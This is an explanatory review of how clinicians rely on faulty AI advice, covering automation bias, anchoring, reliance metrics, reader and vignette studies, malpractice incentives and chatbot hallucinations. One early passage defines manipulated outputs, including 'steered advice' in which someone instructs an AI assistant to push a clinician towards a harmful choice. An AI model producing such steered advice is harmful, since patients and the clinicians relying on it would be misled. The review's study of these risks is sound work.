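# Clinicians' Reliance on Faulty AI Advice and Their Ability to Detect Manipulated AI Outputs

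## What faulty AI advice is and how reliance on it is measured

AI advice in medicine is any diagnosis, risk score, classification or treatment suggestion that an AI system gives a clinician, who then makes the final decision. Some of this advice is wrong, and the usual safeguard is the clinician, who is expected to know the patient well enough to notice the mistake and overrule it. Regulators also rely on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene, and the World Health Organization's guidance calls for qualified professionals to take part in using such systems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them.

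There is some reason to doubt that a doctor's review will catch faulty AI advice. A blood analyser supplies a number, which the doctor interprets. An AI system also supplies the interpretation, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the doctor receives its mistakes as finished conclusions. For a difficult diagnosis, checking the AI's conclusion can take about as much reasoning as making the diagnosis without it.

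Radiologists get AI advice as marks or scores on mammograms, and endoscopists get it as flags on possible polyps during a colonoscopy. On hospital wards, software computes risk scores from patient records and raises an alarm when a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) looks likely. The newest source is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that answers in fluent text. Chatbots have spread quickly. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, the monthly number of US clinicians using the question-answering platform OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Many of them asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a wrong answer.

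### Chance errors, biased models and manipulation

"Faulty advice" covers chance errors, systematic bias and manipulated outputs. A chance error follows no predictable pattern, as when software misreads one chest X-ray but reads a similar one correctly. A systematically biased model errs in the same direction for a particular group of patients, for instance by underestimating the risk of everyone over 80. A manipulated output is an image, text or recommendation that someone has deliberately altered or produced to mislead its reader. This includes steered advice, in which someone has instructed an AI assistant to push the clinician towards a harmful choice.

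The difference matters because a clinician sees one patient at a time and can check for a chance error against the scan or the notes, whereas bias mostly shows up across many patients. Sánchez describes a commercial programme that used past spending on care to estimate how ill patients were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, the programme overlooked many Black patients who needed extra help, and nobody could have seen this from a single patient's score.

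Accidental errors affect patients by chance, and some occur in cases where the mistake is obvious, whereas someone manipulating the advice can choose the patient and support the error with plausible reasons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. The same distinction matters for evidence about clinicians, because a doctor who copes well with accidental errors may not cope with deliberate ones.

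In practice, random errors can be hard to tell apart from biased ones. If an AI system does well on images from one laboratory and badly on images from another, its errors look random to a doctor who does not know where each image came from, but biased to someone who does.

### Automation bias, anchoring and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence that contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation research and predates modern AI. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information. Mosier and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of error that result. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, such as prescribing a drug that the software wrongly recommended.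 An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

Omission errors tend to get less attention than they deserve. Sánchez reports that a sepsis alarm installed in hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes when outside researchers tested it. A missed alarm does no harm if the bedside nurse is already worried, but it does if staff take the lack of an alarm as reassurance. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this habit "AI omission trust".

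Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or number one has seen, whatever its source. A clinician who sees the AI's estimate first may anchor on it, while one who has already settled on a diagnosis may anchor on that and reject a correct AI suggestion. Anchoring can therefore lead clinicians to rely on the AI too much or too little, whereas automation bias always leads them to rely on it too much.

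Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. Trust is an attitude, so a doctor can say they are deeply sceptical of an AI system and still follow its advice. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports and only 17 looked at what the clinicians did.

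Resisting faulty advice is different from detecting it. Clinicians resist faulty advice when they don't follow it, and detect it when they recognise that the advice, or its source, is faulty or manipulated. A surgeon who never reads the AI's suggestions resists every error in them without detecting any. A radiologist may suspect that something is wrong with an image and still report the tumour it shows, because there is nothing else to go on. Experimenters can measure resistance from the clinician's final decision. To measure detection, they have to ask the clinician whether the scan is genuine or the recommendation sound. They also have to ask about genuine material, because a clinician who calls every image fake will identify all the fakes even if they can't tell them from genuine images.

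### How an experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written patient cases, and reader studies, in which they interpret stored medical images with and without AI advice. Both need a reference standard, an answer the experimenters treat as correct, which might come from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts. If the panel is wrong about a case, a clinician who rightly resisted the AI's advice will be marked wrong.

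Experimenters also need wrong advice. Many write the "AI" suggestions themselves and make a fixed number of them false, so they fully control how many errors occur and how bad they are. Others run a working model and use the errors it makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model and asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The model was highly accurate on roughly half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

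Measuring reliance also requires a baseline, the clinician's performance without AI. Rosbach and colleagues had each participant judge the same images twice, first alone and then with AI estimates two weeks later, long enough for memories of the images to fade. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed on a second look even without AI. Without a control group that rereads the images unaided, some of these changes are counted as errors caused by the advice.

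A shorter method is to record the clinician's own answer, show the advice immediately and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance from many fields and found that 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. Experimenters can instead show the advice together with the case. This is closer to using software that displays its result as soon as the doctor opens the file, but it leaves no first answer to compare with the final one. Experimenters can still compare average accuracy between groups, but they cannot tell whether the advice caused a particular wrong answer or the clinician would have been wrong anyway.

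With a first answer on record, four sequences are informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) supplies the names in the last column.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of under-reliance) |

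The remaining sequences, in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, show much less about the AI's influence. Raees and Papangelis explain that an older convention still counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. This includes answers from doctors who were wrong from the start and may have ignored the AI.

The cleanest measure uses only the top half of the table:

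**over-reliance rate = right first answers that became wrong after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice**

A rate of 40 per cent means that when clinicians first judged a case correctly and then saw wrong advice, they abandoned their correct judgement four times in ten.

When a clinical answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees 40 per cent from the AI and settles on 30 per cent has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the clinician adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found an average weight of about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI that found an average of about 0.54. The formula fails when the first estimate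 equals the advice, because it divides by zero. It also doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so a high weight can reflect either good judgement or over-reliance.

### Average benefit and spoiled answers

An AI system can help on average and still make some decisions worse. The net effect of advice on accuracy is

**p × gain − (1 − p) × loss**

where p is the share of advice that is good, gain is the rise in accuracy on cases with good advice, and loss is the fall in accuracy on cases with wrong advice.

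In an invented example, a doctor judges 100 cases alone and gets 75 right. The AI then gives correct advice on 80 cases and wrong advice on 20, and the doctor may revise the original answers.

| Invented example | Good advice | Wrong advice | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right before advice | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 6 | 6 |
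| Right after advice | 76 | 9 | 85 |

The gain is 16 out of 80, or 0.20, and the loss is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. The net effect is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, so accuracy rises from 75 to 85 per cent. Sixteen patients benefit, but six others whom the doctor had judged correctly now have a wrong diagnosis. With the same gain and loss, there would be no net effect if only 60 per cent of the advice were good.

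The published rate of over-reliance also depends on which cases are in the denominator. The same six patients give a rate of 40 per cent if divided by the 15 cases in which the clinician's own answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Dividing by all 20 cases with wrong advice gives 30 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance in roughly this way, as the fraction of interactions with incorrect AI advice in which the user switches to it. Dividing by all 100 cases gives 6 per cent.

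*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the tumour-cell experiment, gives an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This is the 38 right answers that turned wrong after wrong advice, divided by all 560 judgements made with AI, including those with good advice. The over-reliance rate as defined above must be higher, because its denominator is only the right answers that met wrong advice, which are just part of the 560.

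The measured effect of AI advice also depends on the outcome chosen. With AI help, the pathologists' estimates came closer to the true percentages on average. But Rosbach and colleagues also scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that a particular DNA test requires. By this measure, 29 wrong answers became right after correct advice, while 38 right answers became wrong. Which result to emphasise depends on whether the exact percentage or the testing decision matters more to the patient, and I would guess the testing decision does for most patients near the threshold.

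The formula treats p, gain and loss as independent, but they may not be. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate, so a better system could raise both p and the loss. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan are not equally harmful. Under deliberate manipulation, p is no longer a stable property of the system, because an attacker can corrupt the advice for one patient and leave it sound for most others.

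### What these studies cannot show about harm

Vignette and reader studies are good at showing that wrong advice changes decisions, but poor at showing how often this happens in ordinary practice. They usually plant errors far more often than is realistic. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, well above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The average effect in such a study is therefore a poor guide to the effect in a hospital. The separate figures for gain and loss are somewhat more useful because one can combine them with a realistic p, but this works only if clinicians treat a system that errs once in a hundred cases much as they treat one that errs in every third case.

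The study setting could distort the results in either direction. Participants may accept the AI's advice more readily because a careless reading of a stored image harms no one. Rosbach and colleagues left out clinical background information and concede that this may have made their experts less diligent than usual. But volunteers who know they are in a study of AI may watch for mistakes, and they do not have patients waiting. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so general findings about reliance need separate confirmation in doctors and nurses.

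Faulty AI advice can lead a clinician to a wrong answer without harming the patient. A second radiologist or a pharmacist may catch the error, or the wrong diagnosis may lead to the same treatment as the right one, or to one that does no lasting damage. Studies that use written cases and stored images end before any of this happens, and few studies go further. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning in Strong and colleagues' review, only four judged the AI by patient outcomes.

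## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

An emergency doctor might open a chest X-ray and find the AI's wrong diagnosis, pneumonia, already on the screen. The patient's real problem is a little air that has leaked around the top of one lung, which anyone who looks there carefully can see.

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before forming an opinion anchors on it. They find a hazy patch that could fit and pass quickly over the top of the lung. They could still check the diagnosis by magnifying the image, adjusting the contrast and looking up an older scan, but that takes minutes, while agreeing takes one click. If the doctor agrees, the patient gets antibiotics, and the doctor may never hear that the diagnosis was wrong.

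Some evidence supports each part of this explanation, although it comes from separate experiments. Anchoring depends on when the doctor sees the advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves. When software shows its result immediately, the doctor sees the advice first and has no opinion of their own to compare it with.

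*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. One group of readers used software that marks suspicious areas, and another group read the same mammograms without it. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, 21 per cent of the readers who used it reported cancer, against 46 per cent of those who read without it. The readers who used the software may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, or they may have seen the cancer and dismissed it. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

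The evidence on effort comes from outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 online workers extracted greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports while seeing an AI's reading of each figure. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting took extra effort, a result cited by Bengio and colleagues. The workers earned £1.95 for the task and had no stake in the figures, so doctors treating patients might behave quite differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this. Three of the studies it covers gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker automation bias than studies of crowdworkers did. The four studies that found no automation bias had also used experts on suitable tasks.

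Motivation probably helps, but it isn't enough when the clinician lacks the knowledge to check the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice on a skin problem, and only 10 per cent correctly disagreed with it.

### Wrong advice from an AI or from a colleague

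Gaube and colleagues' experiment is the best-known test of whether doctors treat wrong advice differently when they believe it comes from an AI. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Participants saw the same eight cases online, each with a short clinical history, an X-ray in a fully working image viewer and a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones backed by plausible findings.

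Human experts produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record comparable to that of experts in the field. Participants rated the quality of each piece of advice, then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave another.

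Radiologists were about 40 per cent more accurate with good advice than with bad advice, and the other doctors were about 38 per cent more accurate. The label giving the source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

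Because every participant met exactly two wrong diagnoses, the results for individuals are simple to set out.

| Participants | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Accepted one | Rejected both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Internal and emergency doctors | 41.7% | 41.0% | 17.3% |

These shares imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62 per cent. Two cases are very few for identifying a type of person, although Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible". If every radiologist had had a 50 per cent chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25 per cent would have accepted both and 25 per cent would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the experimenters measured, including attitude to AI, significantly predicted which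 doctors were susceptible.

The case itself seems to have mattered more. Bad advice produced especially large gaps in accuracy on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. A doctor who doesn't deliberately check those areas will see nothing that contradicts the AI.

The experimenters counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong, so the experiment measured resistance to bad advice more than diagnostic skill. It also had no group that worked without advice, so nobody can say how many of the wrong answers the advice caused.

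The label result suggests that much of the problem is with advice in general. Doctors followed the same wrong diagnoses at a similar rate when they believed the advice came from a respected colleague. Campaigns to make doctors more suspicious of AI may therefore not address the main problem. The radiologists were already more suspicious of AI, and this didn't help them reject the wrong advice.

The result doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, particularly among the internal and emergency doctors, where the test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.08. And since people wrote the advice, the experiment can't show how doctors respond to the stranger mistakes that real models make. In practice, a doctor can ask a colleague like Dr Johnson how sure she is and what else she considered, which most diagnostic software doesn't allow. A faulty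 model can also reach many more patients than one colleague, because it can give the same bad advice in every hospital that has installed it.

### Doctors who distrust AI and follow it anyway

Nagendran and colleagues tested the gap between attitude and behaviour more directly, with 86 intensive care doctors who prescribed for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases drawn from a pool of 24, choosing a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each patient. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation of which variables had influenced it.

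| Information shown | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are measured from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without any advice. They were statistically significant with AI advice but not with peer advice. The experiment doesn't establish that doctors listen to AI more than to each other. The peer doses were real prescriptions and differed in size from the AI's, so the two sources recommended changes of different sizes. Also, a significant result for one source and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the sources differ significantly.

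Before the experiment, the doctors answered four questions about their enthusiasm for AI. Their enthusiasm was almost unrelated to how close their final doses were to the AI's. The correlation was about −0.08 for fluid and −0.07 for vasopressor, so enthusiasm accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation, and even that could be due to chance. The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice either. After the experiment, consultants rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 out of 5 on average, and doctors in training rated theirs at 2.6.

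Nagendran and colleagues also found that the doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without advice. If the doctors checked the AI's dose, they did so within the time they would otherwise have spent on their own reasoning.

Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so doctors in this experiment who shifted towards the AI's suggestion were influenced by it but not necessarily wrong. A doctor who moved 90 ml per hour towards a good suggestion improved the patient's treatment. The key finding for faulty advice is that a hospital can't identify the doctors at risk by asking them what they think of AI.

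### Anchoring, automation bias and the clock

Anchoring and automation bias both move a clinician towards the AI's answer, but they have different consequences. If the AI moves a pathologist's estimate of tumour cells from 20 to 30 per cent, the estimate crosses the 25 per cent threshold for DNA testing. An equal shift from 50 to 60 per cent does not change the decision.

The tumour-cell experiment described earlier measured both. The experts switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent threshold, rightly or wrongly, in only 67 of 560 judgements. Anchoring was much more common. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own (0.44 against 0.55).

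That 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because experts would have changed some estimates on a second look anyway. If the AI is reasonably accurate, an expert who ignores it but revises an estimate toward the truth will also move closer to the AI's estimate.

Giving the AI's advice a weight near one half may be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark by which people should move about halfway towards advice that is well meant and independent of their first estimate. Averaging two imperfect estimates usually gives a better one, and the experts' average error did fall with AI help. But they also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, which is worrying. They moved less in those cases, so they had some sense that the advice was poor, but they didn't manage to disregard it.

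To test time pressure, the experimenters put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The results were mixed:

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
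| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Experts under time pressure relied on the AI somewhat more, but they didn't abandon correct answers more often. When they did abandon one, their final answers were further from the truth, although 19 cases with widely varying errors are weak evidence for this. Time pressure also makes estimates noisier, which alone could slightly raise the measured reliance. In addition, a countdown on each image doesn't closely resemble the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens still waiting. The experiment gives some reason to expect that rushed staff will anchor more on AI advice, but no good evidence that they will abandon correct answers more often.

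### Lower trust, same acceptance

An October 2026 pilot study suggests that clinicians often accept advice even when they sense that it is poor. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each recommendation and rating their trust in it, participants learned whether it had been correct and won or lost ten points.

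Clinicians rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. They gave these ratings before seeing the correct answer, so as a group they had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and did not accept 16.5 per cent of the right ones (112 of 680).

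The trust ratings don't establish that these clinicians recognised errors and accepted them anyway. The ratings are averages, and the people who gave low ratings may be the ones who rejected the advice. The right and wrong recommendations also came with different cases, which could explain some of the difference in trust. Most participants were nurses, many of whom don't diagnose patients in their daily work. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept a doubtful recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

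The result is more striking because participants received feedback. By the end, each had seen the AI fail 11 times, and the experiment rewarded them for rejecting its mistakes. Few hospitals would keep using a system that failed so often, and doctors rarely have their errors corrected so promptly.

In an exploratory analysis, participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations on cases they found difficult. If a larger study confirms this, clinicians are worse at sensing bad advice on difficult cases, where they most need advice.

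### When deferring is reasonable

So far, accepting wrong advice has looked like a failure of attention or nerve. Sometimes it is the price of a sensible policy. Take a clinician who is right 75 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, and suppose that they answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. In 400 cases their answers would fall like this:

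| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **Total** | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The clinician gets 300 cases right working alone and 340 right by always adopting the AI's answer. The clinician and the AI disagree in 130 cases, and the AI is right in 85 of these, or 65 per cent. A clinician who knows nothing else about a disagreement should therefore side with the AI.

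This policy would score badly in many experiments in this field. In all 45 cases where the clinician is initially right and the AI is wrong, the clinician gives up the right answer, which is an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent. Yet 40 more patients get the right answer than if the clinician had worked alone. A high over-reliance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a clinician is using AI badly.

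Evidence from real patients supports the premise that good AI can help. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists following the standard procedure without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. The trial measured the benefit of the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the AI had scored the image as low risk.

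A clinician who always defers to the AI still gives 60 patients a wrong answer, despite knowing the right one for 45 of them. A clinician who could tell exactly when to overrule the AI would get 385 cases right, or 96 per cent. That improvement is the reason to keep a human in the decision, but it depends entirely on the clinician telling bad advice from good.

The AI here gives good advice in 340 cases and bad advice in 60, so even a small tendency to reject good advice loses many right answers. Overruling the AI raises accuracy only if the clinician rejects bad advice at more than 340 ÷ 60, or about 5.7, times the rate at which they reject good advice. The participants in the vignette pilot rejected 50 per cent of the bad advice and 16.5 per cent of the good, a ratio of about 3. At those rates, a clinician using this better AI would lose 56 right answers and correct 30 wrong ones. The clinician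 would end with 314 right answers, which is more than they would get working alone but fewer than the 340 they would get by never overruling the AI.

The same skill helped in the pilot, where the AI was wrong more than half the time. Participants made the right choice in 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 52 per cent they would have got right by rejecting all the advice. Clinicians who knew that their AI was right 85 per cent of the time would presumably reject less advice, both good and bad, so the total of 314 is an illustration and not a forecast. It still shows that advice to "stay sceptical" is incomplete, because general scepticism makes clinicians reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

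Clinicians might use their own confidence to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. In the tumour-cell experiment, confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when the AI was present, and experts relied on the AI more when they felt surer of the assisted answer. Clinicians can feel sure because the AI's answer matches their own or because it is fluently written. Long experience might provide a better warning.

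Two of the assumptions behind the arithmetic are questionable. The first is that clinicians and AI systems make mistakes independently. They often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes overlap. If the clinician were wrong whenever the AI was, the clinician could catch none of its errors, and always deferring would be the best policy. The second assumption is that the AI is equally accurate for all patients, which makes deference look better than it is. The 85 per cent figure is an average, and a systematically biased model may do far worse for some groups of patients. A clinician who defers because the AI is usually right needs to know that it is usually right for patients like the one being treated, and will seldom have that information.

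### Legal reasons to agree

A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may also have to explain the decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest, which the Axios report identifies as lung cancer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether the participants learned its error rate. In the brain-bleed case, a little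 over 56 per cent sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient after such a disagreement.

These numbers give a radiologist an incentive to agree with an alarm whether or not it is right. A radiologist who dismisses a true alarm fares much worse at trial, while going along with a false one means ordering another scan that the patient didn't need. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. The absence of an alarm may give the radiologist a little legal protection, and it certainly gives no legal reason to look harder.

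When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from one half to one third once they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A later study with a similar brain-bleed case, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, compared different ways of using the AI. It had nearly 300 mock jurors, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. About 75 per cent of them held the radiologist liable after a single reading, against 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan twice. A second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

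The incentive extends beyond radiology and American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in the study rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The physicians stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint.

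In Tacconelli and colleagues' scenario, the patient was harmed every time, but no group rated the doctor higher for rejecting the AI's advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, all three groups rated the doctor higher for accepting. American adults gave average ratings of 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were statistically equivalent. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, but the researchers found no sign of this.

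Mock jurors can show how people might judge a doctor, but the doctor may not be thinking about jurors while reading a scan. A small 2023 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists act differently when they expect the AI's results to be kept on record. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the later sessions, they saw AI results that the experimenters had made up, 12 of them wrong. The experimenters told them before one of these sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the results would be deleted.

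For the eight healthy patients whom the "AI" called abnormal, the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans 51.4 per cent of the time without AI, 80.5 per cent when they thought the AI result would be deleted and 86.0 per cent when they thought it would be kept on file. For the four patients with cancer whom the "AI" called normal, they missed the cancer 2.7 per cent of the time without AI, 26.7 per cent when they thought the result would be deleted and 33.0 per cent when they thought it would be kept. The difference between 26.7 and 33.0 per cent could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who saw through the cover story.

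The record therefore added about six percentage points to each kind of error, compared with 24 to 29 from the wrong advice alone. On this evidence, fear of having a disagreement on record is a minor reason for following bad advice. It could matter more in a hospital, because the radiologists in the experiment knew that none of these patients could sue them.

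## Errors in text written by chatbots

Most of the AI advice described so far was a single label or number, such as "pneumonia" or a dose of fluid. A chatbot's written reply can contain a diagnosis, the findings that support it, several tests to order and a drug with its dose. Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right, so the doctor has to check each one.

Allegretto reports in *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?* that researchers found ChatGPT-3.5 mixed incorrect cancer treatments in with correct ones, and that they thought even experts might have trouble spotting the incorrect ones. Similarly, a chatbot asked about a woman with a swollen calf and failing kidneys might correctly suggest a blood clot and recommend an ultrasound scan, but then give a dose of blood thinner that is unsafe for her kidneys. A doctor who finds the first two points sound may not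 check the third.

Fluent prose may also make a wrong answer more convincing. A junior colleague's hesitant or muddled explanation can reveal that they don't understand a case. A chatbot can justify a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes LLM text as often indistinguishable from expert writing. Doctors can check the chatbot's reasons against the patient's record, and a supporting finding that the patient doesn't have is a clear warning. Judging whether the argument is coherent isn't enough.

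Even a low error rate per sentence adds up. The same article cites work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. About 1.47 per cent contained a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the original material. If such errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a 30-sentence note would be

**1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36**

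The clinicians judged 44 per cent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, about 18 per cent of such notes would contain a hallucination this serious. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true shares of affected notes are likely to be lower.

Omissions are harder to check because there is no sentence to look at, so the doctor has to know what should be there. The AI researcher Maxim Topaz told *Federal Practitioner* that AI tools tend to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language", which can hide an omission.

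### Planted errors and AI-trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the most direct test of faulty chatbot advice, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and later published in *NEJM AI*. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

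Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal resources and could also look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All six recommendations were free of errors for half of the doctors, while for the other half the experimenters had inserted clinically significant errors into three. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

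Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the participant's first-choice diagnosis. The registry entry on MedPath explains that the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong diagnosis none. The preprint gives these results:

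| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

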